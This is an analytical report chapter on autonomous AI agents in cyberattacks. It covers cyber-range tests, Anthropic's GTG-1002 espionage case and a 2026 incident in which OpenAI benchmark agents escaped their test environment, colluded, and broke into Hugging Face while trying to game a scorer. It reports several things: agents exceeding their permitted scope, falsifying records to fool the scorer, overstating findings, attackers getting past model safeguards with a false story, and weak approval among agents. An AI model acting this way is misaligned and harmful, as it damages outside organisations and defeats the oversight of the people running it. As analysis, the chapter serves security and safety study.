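*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) added the missing defender. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 attacked four simulated networks, first alone and then against a defending agent on the same model. The attacker's results were measured by flags captured on the two smaller networks, where each attack lasted an hour, and by machines it gained full control of on the two larger ones.

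| Network | Without a defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 flags with one machine defended, none with all defended |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 flags with one machine defended, none with all defended |
| Large company | 11 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes | 6 machines in 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines in about 48 hours | None in 6 hours 53 minutes |

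An agent that sets off thousands of alerts gains little from its speed when a defender is monitoring it. On the linked organisations, the defender stopped the attacker before it had gained control of any machine. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes, when the monitoring system had logged 4,157 alerts, and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker then spent about six hours trying to get round the block and failed.

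However, the comparison overstates the defender's success. The attacker needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take the 16 machines, whereas the defended run lasted less than seven hours. In an undefended session of just over four hours, the attacker had taken only three machines. On the 30-machine network, the defenders protected every flag by making all the servers unreachable. Protecting Tarn's drawings that way would also stop the engineers from reaching them.

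A defender can also detect an intruder but fail to remove it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues repeated the large-company test with a smaller model as the defender. The smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, but it did not change the passwords and later locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took over 11 machines in under five hours, a result similar to the one with no defender.

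The survival formula assumes that every detection ends the intruder's access, so it needs correcting when some do not. If only half of detections led to removal and the rest changed nothing, the daily chance of losing access would fall from Mandiant's 4.8% to 2.4%, and the chance of keeping it for five weeks would rise from 18% to over 40%.

These results come from a handful of runs, and some of the researchers work for companies that supplied the technology. The defenders also had a map of the network, administrators' passwords and, on the two larger networks, a 30-minute head start. A real company has the map and the passwords, but it seldom knows half an hour ahead that an attack is coming.

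Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) approached the problem from the defender's side in *BlueSTAR*. They point out that logs arrive faster than language models can read them, that a single event is often ambiguous, and that a model free to act without limits could damage the network it is defending. Their system therefore uses fixed, fast responses for known threats and a model to connect evidence over time. They report that it successfully defended two live ranges against attacks that included stolen credentials, simultaneous attackers and intruders who returned to compromise the network again.

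Neither study can be used to estimate the daily chance of detecting an agent that has to stay inside for weeks. In the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the longest attack against a defender lasted half a day. Their most successful defender detected the attacker in 32 minutes. Mandiant's median is about 600 times as long, presumably because real defenders have other work and don't know an attacker is there. If the true chance of detection is about 5% a day, testers would have to watch agents for about 200 days in total to see ten detections. Such a test would be expensive and dull to run, since almost nothing would happen for most of that time.

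### What months without a person would require

A campaign of several months needs more than access to the target. It is work on the scale of a sophisticated criminal group, perhaps ten experienced hackers with a budget of up to $1 million. An AI system that did it without human supervision would need to look after itself as well as the intrusion:

- It would need infrastructure of its own, meaning machines, network connections and software on which to run.
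- It would have to coordinate many copies of itself, with secure communication and a shared record of what each had learned.
- It would need a continuing supply of computing power and money.
- It would have to avoid detection and shutdown, and resist attempts to manipulate it.
- It would have to change its methods and improve its tools as defenders responded.

An operator could supply some of these, for example by renting servers or restoring the system after a shutdown. But each intervention leaves traces that might identify the operator, which is a reason to delegate more of this work to the system.

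Anthropic's cases include partial versions of several items, in separate operations. GTG-20006 automated how it rebuilt its tools, and GTG-10007 had a lead agent divide work among many other agents and keep a shared record. Several groups stole keys to get computing power. In each operation, people set up the system and remained available to change it.

Maintaining all five functions together would be harder than maintaining any one alone, because the campaign could stop if any of them failed. If each function independently had a 90% chance of lasting through any given month, all five would last one month 59% of the time and two months 35% of the time. A person who checked once a day and repaired any failures could keep the campaign going much longer, unless a failure had already alerted the defenders.

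## Human supervision: what operators still decide

A person who checks on an intrusion once a day can repair failures, reject a false finding, stop an action that would alert the victim, or decide that the group has taken enough. The fullest public account of such supervision is of GTG-1002, the 2025 spying campaign in which AI did most of the work and people made the main decisions.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

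Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

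The operators had built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The scaffold split each attack into small technical jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude, recorded the results and moved the operation from one phase to the next. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. The operators relied mostly on ordinary open-source penetration testing tools, so their contribution was mainly in connecting them.

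Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and then made decisions at three gates:

- Before exploitation, they reviewed the flaws Claude had found and decided whether to attack.
- Before lateral movement, they reviewed the credentials Claude had collected and authorised their use, especially on sensitive systems.
- Before the removal of data, they decided what to take and what to keep.

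Between the operators' decisions, Claude surveyed several organisations at once, wrote exploits, worked out which credentials opened which systems, and sorted stolen data by intelligence value.

Some of the approval gates came late in the operation. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude logged in with a stolen credential, copied account details, created an extra account so that the group could return, and downloaded the results before a person approved the final selection. That person could still decide which data the group wanted, but could no longer avoid the risk that someone would notice the download or the new account. If an agent at Tarn Valves copied the whole engineering folder before asking which drawings to keep, the contractor's alarm might already have gone off.

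Anthropic says the operators also had to carefully validate every result Claude reported, because it frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A log-in attempt immediately shows whether a credential works, but somebody has to search the public record and know what the client would count as secret before they can recognise that a supposedly secret document is already on the company's website.

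### How many operations one person could supervise

Anthropic gives two examples with timings. Dividing the AI's working time by the person's gives the number of such operations that one person could in principle supervise at once:

| Example | AI's time | Person's time | Full range | If longer runs need longer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 6 to 120 | 24 to 30 |
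| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 6 to 72 | 18 to 24 |

In the top row, 6 is the shortest run divided by the longest review (60 ÷ 10), and 120 is the longest run divided by the shortest review (240 ÷ 2). Neither combination is likely to be typical, because four hours of work usually leaves more to review than one hour. The last column is based on the assumption that the shortest runs have the shortest reviews and the longest runs have the longest. If so, one or two people at a time could have supervised attacks on all 30 targets.

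Anthropic's headline estimate that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort implies a heavier load. If effort means time, each person could support only four to nine operations. In the flaw example, a review that grows with the run takes only 3–4% of the combined time. Either the examples leave out much of what people did, or Anthropic was not measuring effort in hours.

The division also ignores several things that would reduce the number. Take 25 operations, each needing a six-minute review after every two and a half hours of AI work, which is about the middle of the first example:

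- **Queues.** Requests for approval do not arrive at even intervals. If their timing and length vary at random, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 19 minutes before the person starts on a request. A stolen log-in session might expire in that time.
- **Sleep.** Covering all 168 hours of a week takes just over four people working 40 hours each. That leaves about six operations per member of staff.
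- **Changing between cases.** If the person needs five extra minutes to recall what is happening at each victim, the number at any one time falls from 25 to about 14. Claude's written records of the campaign would help here, since they let one operator take over from another.
- **Checking false findings.** If one report in five contains a claim that takes an hour to check, the average review grows by 12 minutes and the number falls to eight.

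Together, the extra reading and checking would reduce each supervisor's capacity to six or seven operations, or fewer than two per staff member with round-the-clock cover. The penalties are invented, but all are modest. The calculation still omits the time people spend building the scaffold, choosing targets and using whatever they steal.

An operator can again supervise more agents by reviewing less carefully. Two minutes is enough to read a summary and see whether a proposal makes sense, but rarely enough to check that the evidence behind it is genuine. The model under review also writes the summary, and it could mislead a hurried operator as Mythos 5 misled Anthropic's monitors. An operator could therefore approve the work of 120 agents while catching few of their errors.

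### Doubts about the 80–90% figure

Security researchers questioned Anthropic's account soon after it appeared, partly over what the 80–90% figure measures. Anthropic applies the figure to both "tactical operations" and "all tactical work", and describes the human share as a portion of "total effort", though these are different quantities. It bases the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but gives no formula.

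Measuring work by the number of requests sent would attribute nearly all of it to the machine. After a person types one command, a conventional scanner sends thousands of requests to survey Tarn's 60 servers, and the same measure would have given a similar result twenty years ago. Choosing Tarn as the target might take an afternoon's thought and produce no requests.

Anthropic also saw only what passed through Claude, so it could not count the hours that operators spent researching targets, writing the scaffold or working with other tools. Counting those hours would raise the human share. Counting any work by other companies' models would raise the AI share, though probably by less.

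Another objection is the lack of technical evidence. The 13-page published account names no victims and contains no log extracts or indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that let other organisations search for the same intruder. It also omits the exact number of break-ins, any of their dates, and the grounds for attributing the campaign to China. Victims may have wanted confidentiality, and common tools leave few distinctive traces, but neither would prevent Anthropic from publishing the attackers' addresses. It did publish indicators for several cases in its September 2026 report.

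Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this account. It sells the model it describes as doing the work of entire teams of experienced hackers, and it ends the account by urging security teams to adopt AI for defence.

The group had modest success. If "a handful" means five, it broke into 17% of its 30 targets. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 6% to 35%, and there is no figure for what the same group would have achieved by hand. However, a low success rate matters less when each attempt takes operators little time. Even if every target had needed three ten-minute reviews, the reviewing would have taken 15 hours, or three hours per success.

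There is also good evidence in Anthropic's favour. It had the records of Claude's side of the campaign, which no outsider had. Anthropic observed that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out as text, which fits a model that was analysing stolen files itself rather than explaining to a person how to do it. The system's speed is weaker evidence. At its peak it carried out several operations per second, much too fast for a person to have approved each one, but any script can send requests quickly, and 5,000 requests at three per second take less than half an hour.

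Anthropic also reports that the attackers got past its safeguards with a false story and that its model gave them false findings, details that a simple advertisement would have left out. Later cases from other companies add some indirect support. Palo Alto Networks describes a separate campaign, with limited impact, in which an agent searched by itself for other known flaws to exploit after its first attempts failed. Such cases make the division of labour in GTG-1002 credible, but they can't confirm the percentage, which is best read as a rough impression of who did most of the technical work.

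### Criminals who set a goal and left the rest to AI

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that the operating model of GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available software now supplies much of the scaffold. Anthropic says it selected its cases because they were notable rather than typical. Among the 832 banned accounts it mapped separately, few had used AI for lateral movement.

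In most of the operations in the September report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. This short description does not mention human approval before exploitation or the use of stolen credentials. It may omit that detail, but the case of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates suggests that some attackers did not require such approval.

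These criminals steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victim pays. According to Anthropic, they often gave the AI a general goal, such as using a particular credential or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. The AI then examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran programs, summarised the results and repeated the process until it had finished. Very often, the operator may not have understood the systems the AI was working in.

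The criminals often targeted a company because they had already found a way in, such as one of its credentials. One French-speaking operator used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for credentials that developers had left in the code. Those credentials, together with others stolen from a code-hosting site, provided initial access in most of the breaches that Anthropic connects to the operator.

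Another affiliate broke into an online software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. With a review after every one to four hours of AI work, as in the GTG-1002 example, a 34-hour operation would have stopped for 8 to 34 reviews.

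People became more important again after the data had been stolen. In one case, the operators posted material stolen from a technology provider on a public website to press the company to pay. In others, they tried to sell the stolen data. A model could draft the demand, but a person has to decide how much to ask for, whether to believe a victim who says it can't pay, and when to carry out the threat.

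Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, described a still faster operation, which Mandiant had investigated in the second quarter of the year. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), a suspected criminal got into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. In less than six hours, the attacker used a coding chatbot, one prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials from other organisations.

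The agents managed the search for vulnerable systems, fixed problems and changed their network addresses without manual intervention. Because they ran inside the first victim's cloud, their traffic came from a legitimate company's addresses. CyberInsider reports that the instructions worked as playbooks for the agents, and that Google's researchers saw nothing new in the hacking techniques but were struck by how quickly and independently the agents combined them.

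IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* stresses the human part. The attacker had already broken into the cloud before starting the campaign, and a person wrote the prompt and the instructions. Those instructions did some of the work of a supervisor, since they told the agents in advance how to proceed. The known human contributions to the three cases compare as follows:

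| Case | Before the AI started | While it worked | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Targets, scaffold and a false story for the model | Approval at three gates | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | A general goal, often with a stolen credential | Little direction in the fastest cases | Extortion and sale of data |
| Google's six-hour case | Access to a cloud, a prompt and written instructions | No manual intervention in scanning or troubleshooting | Use of the credentials not known |

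The criminal in Google's case saved very little labour by removing the review gates. At the rates in the GTG-1002 example, six hours of AI work would have needed between three minutes and an hour of review. Removing the gates saved more waiting time, because the agents could keep working while the criminal slept or did something else. ITPro quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, who expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

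Google did not regard the case as fully autonomous. Help Net Security quotes its statement that it had not yet observed attackers using "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild". CyberInsider reports a narrower statement, that Google had not yet observed a system that both discovers previously unknown flaws and exploits them without human help. The difference matters because the six-hour campaign did not depend on new techniques, so it could count as autonomous if the definition leaves out discovering unknown flaws. It would still fall short of end-to-end autonomy if that includes the first break-in.

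Two months later, Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google based the forecast on the growing use of ready-made frameworks that manage groups of agents through most stages of an intrusion. The forecast depends on what attackers choose to do as well as what the software can do, so it matters why some of them still keep a person involved.

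### Reasons for keeping a person

Of the reasons for human supervision, the need to check results is the one most likely to weaken as AI improves. GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's claims because many of them were wrong, and a model that makes fewer false claims needs less checking. Attackers can also have software test results directly instead of having a person check them. Help Net Security describes a server on which attackers' software organised and validated more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets in real time. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's September report had agents' findings retested to confirm that they gave working access before adding them to a report on the target. The same person attacked about 30 AI companies in around four days, as many targets as GTG-1002 had.

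Such tests can't show which drawing is final if Tarn's engineers have labelled three files "final". A better model would probably detect more clues, such as dates and references to later changes, so this part of the checking should shrink too, but more slowly.

Choosing goals is different, because the agent's skill doesn't determine what its operator wants. A model could rank Tarn's drawings by likely value, but somebody has to specify that the client cares about only one valve. The operator can put that in the first prompt and leave, but events may make the prompt out of date. The agent might discover that Tarn has cancelled the valve, or find plans for a different product worth ten times as much. It would then have to guess the client's preference or ask.

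Opportunistic theft needs less guidance of this kind. An extortionist can use almost any large collection of customer records from almost any company, whereas a spy usually wants particular information from a particular ministry. This difference would help explain why the ShinyHunters affiliates could work from general goals, while GTG-1002's operators chose each target and decided what to keep. GTG-20006, the suspected Russian group that automated its upkeep, also left targeting decisions to people.

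Fear of exposure is another reason for a gate, and it can outlast large improvements in the model. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is a serious mistake, *q* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the review, including the delay. The gate is worth having when:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

As an invented example, suppose 2% of proposed actions would expose the intruder, a human reviewer catches half of them, and each review takes the equivalent of half an hour's work. If exposure would lose a spy 1,000 hours of work, each review saves ten hours on average. A criminal who would lose only ten hours saves six minutes per review and would do better without it. If a new model makes a tenth as many of these mistakes, each review still saves the spy an hour. Review stops being worthwhile for the spy only when fewer than one proposed action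 in a thousand would expose the intruder. The same model could therefore run unattended for a criminal and under supervision for a spy.

Attackers' current behaviour fits this reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine reports Google's finding that attackers using the new frameworks are giving up stealth for speed and leaving plenty of evidence. Early discovery often matters little to an extortionist who has already taken the data, but a group that hopes to read a ministry's email for years has much more to lose. Google still expects stealth to improve, which would reduce *p* and make unattended operations attractive to more groups.

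For a state, *L* also includes the risk of escalation, in which the victim's government responds with something worse. That government may mistake an intrusion into a power company for preparation for sabotage, even if the agent was only looking for contracts. Ministers and diplomats would face the consequences rather than the operators, so they have reason to insist on approval even when the operators find it a nuisance. More capable agents could strengthen that reason, because they can do more damage in an unsupervised hour.

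The points at which GTG-1002's operators stepped in suggest that they were concerned with more than the model's accuracy. They approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the removal of data. Each of these steps raises the stakes for the attacker and gives the model another chance to be wrong. If accuracy had been the only problem, the operators could have improved automatic tests and let the operation continue whenever a finding passed. However, Anthropic does not report the operators' reasons, and a single approval can both check the model's work and limit the attacker's risk.

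The law may also require a person to authorise a state agency's intrusions. In the United Kingdom, for example, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 generally requires the intelligence agencies to obtain a warrant before they interfere with equipment to collect information. A minister decides whether to issue the warrant, and a judicial commissioner normally has to approve that decision. Only a change in the law could give an AI model the minister's authority, however good the model became at intrusion.

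Not every espionage operation has such a chain of command. According to Anthropic, two of the operators in GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group whose agents kept shared records, were undergraduates. The group's vulnerability research and collection systems kept running while their owners were away. Its AI workflows targeted organisations around the world, but the operators did hands-on work only against victims in China. Anthropic does not explain this difference or identify anyone who authorised the operation.

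An intrusion can be legally authorised without a person approving every step. An agency could obtain a warrant for a particular network and let an autonomous agent work there for weeks, much as it would a trusted employee. The agent would have to recognise the edge of that network without help. If it mistook a supplier's server for one the warrant covered, it could leave the authorised network without reaching a point where it was supposed to ask for approval.

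## Intrusions in which no person directed the steps

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left the network they were supposed to stay in and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. No person chose the target or approved any step. The case is unusually well documented because investigators have Hugging Face's logs as well as the agents' records, including their written reasoning.

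### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack on a practice program and recover a flag. Some of its 898 tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and agents that met such tasks often looked for a way to cheat. They escaped their test environment and reached the internet. They also began exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the agents' message board, and each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved.

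Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' side of the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

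| Date | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator's rights on an internal OpenAI service | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and decided that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service | OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet and found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials that still worked | No known intervention |
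| 11 July | Obtained internal credentials, ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and took full control of a machine | No known intervention |
| 12 July | Spread to further groups of machines and copied private data | No known intervention |
| 13 July | Copied private source code | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16–20 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI noticed the activity in its own network and connected the two |

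Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to its summary in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals, including 7,677 actions on 11 July, or about 320 an hour. About 28% of the actions came before that day, when the agents had not yet extracted anything from Hugging Face's internal systems. The total is probably too low, because Hugging Face worked from logs on a code sandbox and the agents had other routes.

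The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that run Hugging Face's live service. They also obtained internal credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never became part of the product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and data sets.

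Hugging Face discovered the attack when language models that sort its security alerts linked several signals. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The attack ran over a weekend. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its first response was slower.

OpenAI took longer to recognise its own part. Willison recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in an internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs, including the alert in June.

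### Sound checks on a mistaken plan

The agents were good at checking whether a technical finding was real. Before telling the others, the agent that found the 14 credentials confirmed that the accounts could change data on Hugging Face. When the same agent reported that it could read files from a Hugging Face server, a second agent reproduced the result. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

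The agents were much worse at checking whether the attack made sense. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't rely on this method because they believed ExploitGym's scorer, the program that marks the answers, would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they got by cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

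The agents therefore attacked Hugging Face while searching for a way around an obstacle that did not exist. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so an agent that tested the belief about the scorer could not easily tell the others the result. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so agreement among a hundred of them was not much better evidence than one agent's belief.

Some agents also thought Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the practice programs. Those that looked for a connection to the practice programs found none. Wijk and colleagues could not find out where the idea came from.

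The investigators disagree about the agents' main goal. Hugging Face believed they were trying to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI describes their behaviour in similar terms. Wijk and colleagues think the main goal was to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, so most showed an interest in both. An AI system classified the agents' motives, and the researchers had no time to check its work closely.

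The difference affects whether the attack counts as a success. OpenAI says the agents "successfully completed" their objectives, and they downloaded a private file from a related benchmark. But by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. At Tarn Valves, the equivalent would be an agent that got into the file server and copied several folders but did not get the drawings.

### From one server to several clusters

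The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator rights or control of the underlying machines in several clusters, which are groups of machines that a company manages together. They gained much of this access through credentials, because each compromised machine held some that gave access to others, as the sales server did at Tarn.

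This intrusion is better evidence about privilege escalation than any cyber range can provide, because nobody had built the network to be broken into. The intrusion also involved previously unknown flaws. OpenAI, whose models broke in, calls the systems hardened, but Hugging Face has acknowledged that it had to tighten its controls afterwards.

This case is weaker evidence about what one agent can do. An agent on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the attack that had let other agents run commands, and it gained control of a server, but the network blocked its attempts to get wider access. The group could continue despite such failures because every agent could use what any one of them had achieved.

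Sharing explains how a group can complete a chain that almost none of its members could complete alone. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in a hundred can manage any given step. A lone agent would complete three steps in a row once in a million attempts. If 700 agents try every step and share each success, at least one will manage a given step 99.9% of the time, and the group will complete a 32-step chain about 97% of the time. Alarms and weaknesses the agents have in common would lower that figure, as they would for XBOW's fresh agents.

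The investigations give no success rate. OpenAI mentions various other attempts that failed but does not say how many. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents used the same message board to attack other organisations.

### Two and a half days inside

The agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for about two and a half days, according to the company's timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. One agent wrote a small program that let agents keep sending instructions to the compromised servers. The agents also collected several kinds of credentials, so losing one would not have ended their access.

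The agents' knowledge outlasted any single agent. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent later organised hundreds of others. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. The remaining agents still joined Hugging Face's private network that evening and copied its source code early the next morning, although the number of recovered actions on 12 July was half that of the day before.

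Nobody has explained why so many agents stopped together. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the agents' runs. If someone at OpenAI shut down a batch of tests for an unrelated reason, that person cut the attack short without knowing about it.

The sudden stop also makes it hard to judge how well Hugging Face removed the intruders, because much of the group had already gone when the company cut off access on 13 July. One of the remaining agents took the resulting error to mean the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. There is no sign that any of them got back in, but the full group might have tried harder.

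At the 4.8% daily chance of detection that Mandiant's median implies, an intruder would last two and a half days 88% of the time. The attack therefore provides little evidence about whether agents could stay inside Tarn for five weeks.

The agents kept access to OpenAI's own systems for longer. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights. But OpenAI had expected unusual activity from a cybersecurity test, so when the June alert led its staff to ExploitGym, they had an innocent explanation for what they saw. The contractor at Tarn would have no such explanation for a stranger on the file server.

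### Approval by other agents

People at OpenAI chose the benchmark, wrote the instructions, turned off some safeguards and decided how long the agents could work. They told each agent to use only one particular flaw. Wijk and colleagues read or analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, most of which were missing a small amount of activity. After trying to trace a random sample of 100 messages to their authors, they estimated that the agents in these records wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is strong evidence that no person was secretly giving orders.

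In place of supervision, the agents assigned each other work, asked for approval, and announced holds and vetoes. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. But only a quarter of the 100 agents in the sample on motives had joined because of an assignment or a division of labour, so most seem not to have needed an order.

Some of these arrangements worked much like a decision gate. When a shared file disappeared and the agent in charge of it did not answer, another agent announced a countdown and replaced the file only after nobody objected. The agent in charge later returned and thanked it. On 13 July, agents that had an attack on an OpenAI service ready waited for a signal from the others before going ahead.

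Other approval gates provided no real control. One agent proposed a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and treated silence as consent. Another acted on a signed instruction without verifying the signature.

The agents rarely restrained one another. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether the attack was ethical. One refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, but it raised the idea with the others first, and ethical objections stopped it. But more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack.

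No agent had the information to know that the operation should stop. A researcher at OpenAI could have told them within a minute that the scorer did not read their records, or that a task was impossible. The group at Tarn would likewise need someone to tell it if the client cancelled the order for the drawings, because an agent would find nothing on Tarn's network showing that it should stop.

The finer details warrant caution. The records were too long for three people to read in six days at OpenAI, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, read much of the material. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. About 7% of the records also contained small falsifications that agents had made while testing ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could examine and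 could remove non-public information from their report. A reader commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called these terms extremely restrictive.

### What criminals could copy

Several of the conditions behind this attack would be hard for a criminal to reproduce. The main model was never available to the public, and OpenAI has restricted access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol is public, but with filters against cyber misuse that OpenAI had turned off for the test. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Criminals can sometimes get around such filters, as the operators of GTG-1002 did with a false story, but to repeat this attack they would have to do so for hundreds of agents over several days.

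OpenAI also reports that its agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its former level when they ran with the instructions and software its customers get. This result is reassuring about accidents but less relevant to crime, because it measures what agents do when nobody has asked them to attack anything.

The cost of the attack is unknown because OpenAI withheld the agents' budgets. Many of the agents' records ran to millions of tokens each, and Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits on the analysis alone. A criminal might spend less than OpenAI did, because an attacker could connect a few hundred agents from the start. OpenAI started tens of thousands, and only about 1,200 of them ended up on the message board.

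The agents also had no reason to fear being traced. During its investigation, Hugging Face found an OpenAI server's name and an outside account where the agents had stored stolen material, which helped the two companies confirm that they were looking at the same attack. A criminal who left similar traces might go to prison, and avoiding them would take time and rule out some of the quickest routes.

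Their aim was also undemanding, since they were looking for information and could leave as soon as they found it or stopped looking. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. A spy who wanted to read the next month's email would have needed to keep access after the weekend, and an extortionist would have had to deal with the victim.

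In other respects a criminal would have an easier job. The agents had not been told to attack Hugging Face, had to improvise their cooperation, and spent days acting on a false belief about the scorer. A criminal could give agents a clear goal and a proper way to work together. OpenAI expects attackers to build groups of agents deliberately and to use them in more sophisticated attacks than this one.

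Safeguards can also hinder the victim. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' filters rejected the logs because they contained real attack code. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an openly published model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. A company without such a model ready would have lost that time while the agents kept working.

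### The cases that Sysdig reported

Sysdig, a cloud security company, has described criminal intrusions in similar terms. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* summarises one that Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026. The attacker broke into a program that its owner had left open to the internet, took two cloud credentials from the machine, and used them to obtain another key and copy a database, all in less than an hour. Sysdig applied the term "AI-agent-led" only to what followed the break-in, so a person may have chosen the victim and carried out the break-in.

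That summer, Sysdig went further and called a ransomware attack fully agentic. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The label refers to who carried out the technical steps inside the victim's network. Even in a fully agentic attack, a person normally has to decide on extortion beforehand, supply the agent with a model and machines to run on, and arrange a way to receive the money.

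Victims also find it difficult to establish that nobody was directing an agent. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had driven the intrusion "end to end", before it knew which model was involved or who was running it. The company turned out to be right, but its logs recorded only what the attackers had done. OpenAI provided the proof that no person had told them to do it. Criminals do not publish their prompts, so unless investigators recover them, a claim of full autonomy in a criminal case rests largely on the speed and style of the attack.

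### Whether the judgement of February still holds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said in February that nobody had reported a real attack run from end to end by an AI system. That was correct about the public record, but a Claude model had already broken into a real organisation during a test in January. Anthropic disclosed the intrusion only later.

The attack on Hugging Face overturns the judgement if end-to-end autonomy means only completing an intrusion without human direction. The agents found their own way in, gained privileges, moved through the network and took private data. The attack is a weaker counterexample if the term means achieving a goal that an operator has set. OpenAI had asked for solutions to ExploitGym tasks, and the intrusion was unwanted and did not produce them.

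The February assessment attributed the lack of cases to AI systems' inability to carry out long sequences of steps reliably. That explanation also needs revising. The agents at Hugging Face still drew wrong conclusions, misread errors and sometimes wrecked their own runs, but the attack could continue because hundreds of them were sharing what they found. An assessment based on a single agent's reliability would have underestimated the group.

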